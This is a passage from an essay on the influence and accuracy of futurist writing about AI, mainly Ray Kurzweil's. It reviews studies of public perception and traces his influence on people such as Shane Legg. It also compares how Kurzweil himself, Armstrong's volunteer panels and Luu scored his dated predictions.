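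Experiments show that short texts can change what people think about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

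The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points. That is a smaller share of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also wrote that too little is known about the impact of stories about AI.

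A smaller experiment suggests that a text may change people's opinion of AI more easily than their forecasts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed the answers of 97 Americans who read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But their combined answers on whether AI would replace human work, including whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, hardly changed. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

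This part of the study had no control group, and its questions about work mixed what people expected with what they preferred. In the main experiment, which was better controlled, the other 718 participants read versions of neutral articles about AI that did or did not describe it in human terms, and the wording made little difference. This suggests that a futurist's claims matter more than whether he writes that machines "think".

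Beliefs can also resist persuasion. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people kept their high expectations of an AI system even after reading negative descriptions of it. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a message can change which mental capacities people believe a chatbot has.

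Changing a belief may not lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Trippenbach works for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so he has an interest in finding messages that work.

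Temperament may influence both what people read and what they expect. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) propose that imagined futures and people's psychology shape each other, and that together they affect activism, laws and engineering. They tested part of this using forecasts that 2,401 Americans made in 2021 and 2023 about how humanity would treat AI that could feel. People's politics and their tendency to see minds and human traits in machines and other non-human things both helped predict all six forecasts. These are correlations, and the analysis didn't account for whether participants had read futurist books.

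Nobody has tested the direct influence of futurist books on the public, though a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give some people a chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer* and others a chapter on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups when they expect human-level AI, immediately and again a month later. By a rule of thumb for drug trials, detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 256 people in each group (16/0.25²). Hoes and Gilardi's result would be roughly that size if answers typically vary by one point.

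### Old dates in new headlines

Newspapers reach far more people than futurist books do. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. About 8,000 paragraphs mentioned AI or robots, and they paid three people to label the hopes and fears in each one, including good and bad versions of the singularity and of merging with machines.

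Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Favourable mentions of merging with AI became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control also rose, to more than triple its 1980s level.

The steep rise in coverage began ten years after *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and four years after *The Singularity Is Near*, which doesn't fit a simple account in which Kurzweil's books drove it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page newspaper story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The books may have helped prompt that meeting, however. Horvitz organised it, and he told the newspaper in 2009 that computer scientists had to respond to popular notions of superintelligent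 machines.

A count of articles can't show what readers believed. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in talk of losing control on the discussion site Reddit, but newspapers and Reddit users could have been reacting to the same events. Later researchers have sometimes overstated the study's findings. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites it for the claim that optimistic news and entertainment help inflate people's expectations, although the study measured neither entertainment nor the expectations of newspaper readers.

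The press does keep Kurzweil's forecasts in circulation. In June 2026 a clip of him predicting longevity escape velocity went around the world, according to Hopewell, who told his Australian readers that the claim wasn't new. Ten days later the Kazakh news site Karavan published a much darker forecast from a "famous futurologist", with an image whose file name identifies him as Kurzweil. Other outlets followed:

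| Date in 2026 | Country | Forecast | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Australia (Hopewell) | Longevity escape velocity by about 2032 | In 2001, Kurzweil expected it within ten years |
| July 2 | Kazakhstan (Karavan) | Neural networks enslave humanity in 2046 | In 2005, he predicted a merger with AI by 2045 |
| July 3 | Israel (Gefen) | Victory over old age in 2032 | Same as for Australia |
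| September 24 | Hungary (itmania.hu) | Human intelligence multiplied up to a millionfold by 2045 | In his 2024 book, with the date from 2005 |
| November 7 | Croatia (Orf) | Singularity within 19 years | The 2045 date, from 2005 |

Orf's article first appeared in Popular Mechanics, and the Hungarian page embeds a post from the same magazine, so the apparent interest in two countries may come largely from one American article.

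Orf had written a very similar piece the year before, *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025). Kurzweil's date stayed at 2045, so a year later the headline changed to 19 years and looked like news. The text still quotes Kurzweil as sticking to his "five-year" forecast for AGI. He meant 2029 when he said it in 2024, but someone reading it in 2026 would think he meant 2031.

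Several of these outlets were fairly careful. The Hungarian article opens by saying Kurzweil has "again" made a bold prediction, but then explains that he made it decades ago and that it isn't established science. Hopewell quotes sceptics at some length. Coverage in Kazakhstan, however, predicted slavery instead of the merger with machines that Kurzweil promised.

Repeating these forecasts probably has some effect on what people expect. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants changed their ratings after reading only a few headlines. The repetition is well documented, but nobody has measured how it affects expectations in the case of these forecasts, so its influence is only plausible.

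### People who build and fund AI

A book can have a large effect through a few readers if they have money or unusual skills. Kurzweil and his allies sought out such people. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 that Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week graduate programme. The fees show that some people with large budgets took the ideas seriously, but they don't show what those people did afterwards. Praise from insiders is also weak evidence. In Penguin Random House's sample of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Diamandis, who founded the university with Kurzweil, calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age".

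The Singularity Summits, which Kurzweil, Yudkowsky's research institute and the investor Peter Thiel helped to start in 2006, had a more visible result. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, used the 2010 summit to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first big investors. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings, which were meant to prevent a disaster, helped to speed up the development of AGI.

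A futurist book also helped Kurzweil get a job at Google. By his own account, he showed Larry Page, then the company's head, a draft of *How to Create a Mind* in 2012 and asked him to invest in a company based on its ideas. Page suggested that he do the work at Google instead. But Google was already investing heavily in AI, and other researchers there developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

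Legg is the clearest case, because he has described the influence himself. He read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001, while working as a software engineer. In an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, he said the book's important points for him were that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028.

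According to TIME's 2023 profile, Legg took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in AI in 2003, met Hassabis in 2009 while working as a researcher in London, and founded DeepMind with him and Suleyman the next year. Legg was recalling a decision from two decades earlier, and people often remember such decisions as neater than they were. But he had already given the 2028 estimate in a 2011 interview, long before it became fashionable.

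Kurzweil seems to have influenced Legg's choice of career rather than his methods. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg connects today's language models with the theories of Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. In those theories, a very good predictor of sequences is most of what a general intelligence needs.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the book. Suppose it raised the chance that Legg would go into AI research by 50 percentage points, and that his doing so raised the chance of a company like DeepMind by 40 points. The book then raised the chance of such a company by 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points. Nobody knows the real numbers, but influence shrinks with each additional step, even when every step has a large effect.

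Donoho gives futurists much of the credit for the public story but none for the technology. He thinks shared data, shared code and open competitions drove the progress, and that it would have happened in much the same way with other people in place of the famous names.

The book's arguments did not persuade everyone in the field. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, thought his forecast "pretty crazy" for years, then abruptly changed their minds in 2023. They had long known about such forecasts, so they were probably persuaded by the machines' performance. Kurzweil similarly claimed to have read the evidence earlier than other experts, rather than to have persuaded them. He told Science Friday that experts who had once expected human-level AI to take a century now agree with him, and that he had been right because of his graph of computing prices.

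The evidence shows that futurist writing influenced some of the people who built AI. It plausibly also changed how soon powerful AI arrived, but no one can test what would have happened without the books.

### How a promise attracts money

Sociologists study how forecasts can help bring about what they describe. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues argue that promises about a technology attract investment, give scattered researchers a common goal and make the work seem legitimate. Researchers who have raised money on a promise are under pressure to deliver it.

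At DeepMind, a forecast that had changed one engineer's career probably also influenced hiring. Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive, to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Applicants who couldn't take it seriously were presumably less likely to join. By 2023 he had started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff.

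Futurist writing can also attract funding when its predictions don't come true. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian W. Patrick McCray follows people who combined grand visions of the future with detailed engineering studies and a talent for publicity. One was Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* did much to make nanotechnology famous. He described molecular manufacturing to a US Senate subcommittee in 1992, and in 2000 President Clinton announced a large national nanotechnology programme. Drexler's ideas helped to create the field, but the scientists who joined it chose problems they knew how to work on, and most of the money went to chemistry, materials and electronics. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assemblers he described.

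### The critics of motive and ideology

Some of the strongest claims about the influence of futurist ideas come from their critics. The term TESCREAL, used in the 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the paper, argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI and inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction help companies avoid responsibility for the harm they are doing now. Gebru and Torres would prefer AI systems with specific purposes, which engineers can define and test properly.

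The historical argument has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, also led the British Eugenics Society. Funders and founders have moved between several of these movements. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, or whether people who hold it today share Huxley's views. The label also groups together people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent anyone from building it.

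In *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues that these futures appeal to technology billionaires because they turn every problem into one that technology can solve, justify endless growth and offer an escape from death. His chapter on Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, opens with Kurzweil's father, who died of a heart attack in 1970. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes that an AI will one day use them, along with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, to create a convincing replica of him.

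Grief may well explain why Kurzweil wants this so much, but it has no bearing on whether the technology will work. Becker's stronger objection is that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain.

The claim that futurist stories distract people from present harms is easier to test. *WHO and artificial intelligence* describes sustained criticism that talk of singularity and superintelligence is too speculative, hides political motives and draws attention away from existing problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint about talk of an AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* replies to them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about catastrophe didn't consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. One experiment hinted that readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the next found no drop.

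Those results are about individual readers, but Gebru and Torres are more concerned with companies and governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether stories about the distant future affect funding, expertise and regulation. A government office has a limited budget and staff, so it could neglect present harms even if voters worry about them as much as before.

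Ideology probably explains early investment in AI better than recent investment. When DeepMind started in 2010, it had no product and most researchers dismissed its goal, so its first investors needed some other reason to believe in it. The large AI companies of 2026 have paying customers and powerful rivals, so they would have strong reasons to keep going even if all their employees stopped believing in the singularity.

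## Scoring Kurzweil's dated predictions

Shane Legg and other early believers acted on Kurzweil's forecasts long before anyone could check them. Many of the dates have since passed, including 2009 and 2019, for which *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes separate predictions. Kurzweil gave himself a score of 86 percent for 2009, a panel of volunteers gave him 42 percent for the same year, and Luu gave him 7 percent on a list that covers several dates. Much of the disagreement is about how to score a prediction.

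### The choices behind a score

A grader first has to decide how many predictions a book contains. Kurzweil counted 108 in January 2010 and 147 that October, and his score fell from 94 to 86 percent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements.

Splitting a paragraph into separate claims affects its score because Kurzweil often puts a good guess and a bad one in the same paragraph. Suppose a paragraph makes three unrelated claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. Someone who grades the claims separately will give the paragraph 60 percent on average, but all three claims will be right only about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). In a first attempt described in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five at least partly true. A reader who required every part to be right accepted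 one or two of the same ten.

Some claims also depend on each other. If a grader counts four linked successes as four hits but four linked failures as one miss, a record that is half right scores four out of five. One of Armstrong's readers suspected that Kurzweil might have done this, though nobody has shown that he did.

Splitting can also produce very easy predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks even though the technology never arrived, which made the second part true automatically. Armstrong told his assessors not to penalise trivial predictions, because many things look obvious only in hindsight. That rule is reasonable, but it means a high score doesn't show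 much foresight unless the predictions were hard.

Graders also have to decide how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. Kurzweil said he had made his predictions by decade, so he counted those likely to come true within a year or two as "essentially correct". He reasoned the same way about his forecast that a machine will pass as human in conversation by 2029, saying his vision would still be essentially right if it happened in 2033.

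When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast that is only a few years early can still be wrong by a large factor. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009. When a critic called this laughably wrong, he replied that IBM was building such a machine for 2012, which made the forecast about three years early. But by Kurzweil's own figures, the planned machine was nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one in late 2010, so he had overestimated the speed about eightfold.

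Scoring also depends on how one interprets words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips by 2009, and he marked this correct because makers of image sensors and some other components were stacking their circuits. In IEEE Spectrum, the science journalist John Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 6 percent of the non-memory market by 2015. Kurzweil also defended his prediction that people would commonly use translating telephones, although the earliest app he cited had come out only in June 2009.

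Finally, authors have an interest in scoring their own predictions highly, but outside judges have biases too. Like some people in opinion polls, they may tend to agree with whatever statement they read. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing for this by giving some graders reversed predictions, such as "technology X will not be everywhere", and checking whether the approval rates for the original and reversed versions added up to more than 100 percent.

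### Computers in clothing and jewellery

One disputed prediction illustrates these choices. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as watches, rings and earrings. In 2010 he graded this correct. His examples included music players worn on sleeves, phones in pockets, chips in hearing aids, health monitors woven into underwear, and an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole. He also cited a market research firm's count of about 500 million processors put into wearable products in 2009.

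Kurzweil was right that "personal computer" shouldn't be limited to the desktop machines sold under that name, since a smartphone is also a computer for personal use. But his examples also have to meet the prediction's other conditions.

| Example | A personal computer? | Common in 2009? | Embedded in clothing or jewellery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone in a pocket | Yes, if it is a smartphone | Yes | No |
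| Music player on a sleeve | Arguably | Yes | No, only attached |
| Chip in a hearing aid | Not in ordinary usage | Yes | No |
| Health monitor in underwear | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Running shoe with a processor | Not in ordinary usage | No | Yes |

No product in the table clearly meets all three conditions. The prediction looks correct only if different products can meet different conditions, with a phone meeting "common" and a shoe meeting "embedded". Kurzweil defended the prediction by writing that computers "are indeed embedded in shirt pockets", but a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt.

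A grader could mark the prediction correct by counting any chip that serves one person as a personal computer, but by that definition it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because people had been wearing digital watches since the 1970s. Rennie made the same objection to Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If Kurzweil meant only that people would carry small digital devices, many in his audience already did.

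Armstrong's instructions to his assessors, in a companion post also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, contain a better test. A prediction counts only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. An entrepreneur who believed this one might have spent the next ten years trying to sell computerised earrings, so it was wrong for 2009, although smartwatches have since made part of it true.

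### How 86 percent spread

Kurzweil published his full self-assessment partly in answer to a blogger, Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil objected that seven failures say little about a list of more than a hundred, which was fair. He then went through all 147 and gave a grade and a reason for each:

| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions | Share |
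|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 127 predictions, or 86 percent. Kurzweil gave his reasons, so readers can see how generously he graded himself. He had predicted that most users would have servers at home or in the office, and he marked this correct because most people keep their files on a main computer. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a printer, and noting that multi-core processors would soon push the number past twelve.

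Other people repeated the figure without the reasons. Luu quotes an article in which Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, praised Kurzweil's "stunning 86% accuracy rate". Diamandis described the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, but they were the predictions for a single year in a single book. His article also linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which is a different set. Luu found other writers making similar claims, apparently based on the same figure.

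Reviewers who didn't know Kurzweil were less impressed. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes went through the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong. The magazine singled out the claim that advances in computing had "resulted in continued economic expansion", because 2009 fell in the worst recession for decades.

### The volunteers' verdict

Armstrong wanted judges with less at stake. Eighteen people volunteered through the discussion sites Less Wrong and Reddit, and nine of them graded statements as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said that they couldn't decide. Each judge followed a separate random order, so that nobody could choose only the interesting statements. They were to judge each statement by what a reader in 1999 would have understood, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong did allow the predictions two extra years, to the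 end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format.

The volunteers made 531 judgements, about three per statement. They rated statements true or weakly true in 42 percent of these judgements, and false or weakly false in 46 percent. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the judgements, but giving each person equal weight hardly changed the result.

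A second group worked through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds. Their 204 judgements were harsher than the first group's, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. They could choose which statements to grade and see each other's answers. They also weren't told to ignore neighbouring predictions, so one bad miss may have lowered the grades of the statements around it. The first group's result is therefore more reliable.

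Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging himself. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) went further in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calling 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They thought the result supported Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing more than it supported his personal judgement.

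A score of 42 percent is hard to judge without knowing how other people would have done. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent is much better than chance, but predictions like these have no obvious chance rate. One reader suggested having non-experts say in advance which of a futurist's predictions they believed, and comparing the scores later. Another remembered doing something similar at school when the book came out, marking agreement or disagreement beside each prediction.

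In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people took part, 24 of them graded every statement, and together they made 3,078 judgements. Kurzweil did much worse:

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

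Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time, and those for twice as far ahead got a little over half as many favourable grades. The comparison is rough because the panels and statements were different, but it is a reason for caution about his forecasts for the 2040s.

Luu objects that Armstrong's percentages are meaningless because Armstrong pooled all the judgements even though people could skip statements. This matters little for the 2020 study, where about 82 percent of the judgements came from people who skipped nothing. But Luu is right that the 12 percent figure is the share of judgements that were "true", not the share of predictions.

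He prefers to average the grades for each statement, with true as 1 and false as 5, and round to the nearest grade. Only three of the 105 statements then count as true, and 32 count as false. This standard is strict. If 29 of 34 people called a statement true and the other five called it false, its average would be 1.59, which rounds to 2, so it would not count as true. The standard is equally strict about counting a statement as false, yet the predictions for 2019 still included about ten times as many clear misses as clear hits.

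### Luu's 7 percent

Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, using the version online when the article came out. He left out items that were too vague to judge or that he didn't want to look up, and judged 4 of the remaining 59 correct. With looser criteria for inclusion, the score was 7 out of 62, or 11 percent.

Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions as written and counted near misses as misses. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers, so the whole item failed. For 2019 Kurzweil had predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks had become the most important technology in AI by then, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, had not caught on. Luu marked the item wrong because it required both.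 That reading is fair, but someone who had believed the prediction in 1999 and gone into neural networks would have done extremely well.

Luu says 7 percent would be respectable for someone who makes very bold predictions if the correct ones were bold too. But the ones he accepted included predictions that didn't need the law of accelerating returns, such as continued growth in the world economy, better translation software and wide use of cochlear implants, whose numbers kept rising at about the same slow rate as before.

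### Why one author gets 86, 42 and 7 percent

| Grader | What was graded | Allowance for lateness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | A year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | Two years | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements about 2009 | Two years | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | None | 24% |
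| Luu | 59 items, mostly about 2019 | None | 7% |

Allowances for lateness explain very little of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 percent and the 42 percent from Armstrong's volunteers. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil would still have 78 percent, and the volunteers allowed about as much delay as he did. The two lists also come from the same book and are similar in length, so most of the gap must come from how the judges understood the wording and what they believed about the world in 2009.

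Kurzweil may have thought that new products were more widespread than they were, since he follows technology closely and knew of a prototype or a recent launch for almost every prediction. The volunteers may have made the opposite mistake and missed products that already existed. One of Armstrong's readers proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction to see how many grades changed. This would be a useful test, although volunteers who read only the defence would probably grade too generously.

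The gap between 42 and 7 percent comes more from the list and the marking scheme. About three-fifths of Luu's items concern 2019, for which Armstrong's volunteers also gave low grades. Wikipedia's editors probably also chose the more striking predictions and left out some safe ones. Luu also gave no credit for "weakly true" predictions. By that stricter standard, the volunteers' figures fall to 27 percent for 2009 and 12 percent for 2019, which makes Luu's 7 percent much less of an outlier.

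The 42 percent figure is the most useful guide to how far to trust a typical prediction that Kurzweil's book makes about the world ten years later, because several judges with no stake in the result scored a nearly complete list of the predictions. The 86 percent figure mainly measures whether Kurzweil could find a reading of each prediction that fitted something in the world.

### Which subjects he got right

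Kurzweil predicted software better than most other things. A reader who revisited Armstrong's 2013 results in 2020 noted that speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation had become good only in the previous few years, which nobody extending the trends of 1999 would have expected. The reader also thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology.

His record on hardware is mixed. He seems to have predicted what people would buy better than how engineers would build it. He correctly expected people to use mainly portable computers, and laptops first outsold desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008. He was also right that small personal devices would store data without moving parts. But he expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computing by 2019, and chip makers still use silicon.

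Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality scored worst. Five of the statements about 2019 got the lowest grade from every assessor who judged them, and all five concerned simulated presence or touch. He had expected that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, that artificial touch would be fully convincing, and that people would often prefer virtual sex even when a partner was nearby.

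Kurzweil's medical predictions also did badly. Luu notes that he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019, and that he expected robotic legs for paraplegic people in the early 2000s, but they were still not in meaningful use in 2022. Some of the predictions are ambiguous. Rennie points out that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* says only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. But in a dialogue in the same book, a character from the future tells Kurzweil that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to make that prediction.

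The two statements about 2019 with the best average grades were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. Armstrong defended both because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopian changes. They are good predictions, but they concern problems that Kurzweil thought faster computers wouldn't solve.

### Right but early?

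Kurzweil's defenders often say he predicts the right developments but dates them about ten years too early. Some readers of his book thought its description of 2009 fit 2019 fairly well. If the defenders are right, a reader could add ten years to his forecasts and otherwise trust them.

A score that improves with age is weak evidence for this. Most of his predictions say that some technology will exist or become common, and such a statement usually stays true once it has become true. His score would therefore rise over time whether his dates were off by five years, by fifty or by a different amount for each prediction. (There are exceptions. His forecasts that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020, but a pandemic was the cause.)

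A better test is whether the delays are similar. Luu's notes often record what had happened by the time he was writing in 2022:

| Prediction | Predicted for | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing interest in neural networks | 2009 | Interest surged in 2012 | About 3 years |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | 1985 | Usable on computers around 2013, with many corrections | About 28 years |
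| Telephones that translate conversations | Early 2000s | Good enough to help a tourist by 2022 | Well over 10 years |
| Robotic legs for paraplegic people | Early 2000s | Not in meaningful use by 2022 | About 20 years or more |
| Computer cables disappearing | 2009 | Still common in 2022 | More than 13 years |

The delays run from about three years to nearly thirty, so no single correction would have fixed them all. Some of the predictions that Kurzweil called essentially correct in 2010 have also not yet come true. One was that people would have a dozen computers on their bodies, but someone with a phone, a smartwatch and wireless earbuds has about four.

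Another possibility is that everything takes about twice as long as Kurzweil expects. For predictions ten years ahead, this looks the same as a ten-year delay, but the two soon diverge:

| Date he gave in 1999 | If he is always ten years early | If everything takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Kurzweil's 2005 book dated the singularity to 2045, which would become 2055 if his predictions come true ten years late and 2085 if they take twice as long as he expected. When Armstrong published his 2020 results, one reader gave the ten-year theory a 15 percent chance of being right and the doubling theory 25 percent. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, and Luu's notes support him. Kurzweil's date could also prove more accurate than either theory implies, since AI has lately been advancing much faster than robotic legs.

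Many of Kurzweil's critics said that his predictions would take centuries or never come true, and a prediction that comes true ten years late is more accurate than that. Anyone in 1999 who thought that computers would never translate a conversation, for example, was more wrong than he was. But Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his own products well, and Rennie noted that a business that had relied on his dates for self-driving cars or translating telephones could have been in trouble.

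## How other futurists fared, and why

Kurzweil's scores don't show whether he is unusually good or bad at prediction. Nobody has asked several futurists the same questions about the same year, so the only comparison comes from people who have graded other authors' old predictions, each by their own rules.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright had a panel check the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that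 had come true and 3 for "Not Yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. That cut-off is fairly strict, because a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would fail.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no other field, including health, defence and transport, did better than about 50 percent. The judges graded the forecasts of satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers among the best, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. If a fifth of the forecasts were about computers and communication, only about 36 percent of the rest were correct.

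Albright thinks Kahn and Wiener did well on computers because the trend was already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, so more people could experiment with them, which kept the trend going. This supports Kurzweil's method in computing, where he first used it, but not his extension of it to medicine. The economist John Kay suggests that progress in electronics may have misled people about progress in other fields. Someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened.

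Like Kurzweil's scores, the 45 percent has no benchmark, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, though. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser worked out the minimum probability they gave the innovations on that list by looking at a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one mean a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

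Andy Hines, a professional futurist, graded the same hundred forecasts. He found that 49 percent had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25 percent were close. He had hoped for better, since he and his colleagues had put their own accuracy at about 67 percent.

### Luu's other futurists

Luu took his authors from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which kept him from picking people he already thought were bad. He compared them with a few people who aren't usually called futurists.

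| Author | What Luu graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | Part of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% (8 of 79) |
| Alvin Toffler | Part of *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |
| John Naisbitt | Part of *Megatrends* (1982) | Mostly too vague to score |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Predictions from 2004 | 50% (4.5 of 9) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Public bets | 100% (23 of 23, by Caplan's count) |
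| Bill Gates and colleagues | Microsoft memos from the 1990s | Too vague about dates to score, but mostly right in outline |

Kaku called some of Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous" and thought physicists were especially good at seeing the broad outlines of the future. He expected a microprocessor to cost one cent by 2010 and a tenth of a cent by 2020. Unlike most futurists, he saw that silicon chips would run into trouble, but he was too sure that optical, molecular, DNA or quantum computers would have to replace them.

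Kaku's score of 3 percent is based on few predictions, because Luu stopped somewhere in the middle of the book and left out everything that Kaku said "may" happen. Luu adds that the score would be 6 percent if he had given one prediction full marks instead of half. That implies he gave half a mark in total across about 17 predictions, which are too few to show that Kaku was worse than Dixon.

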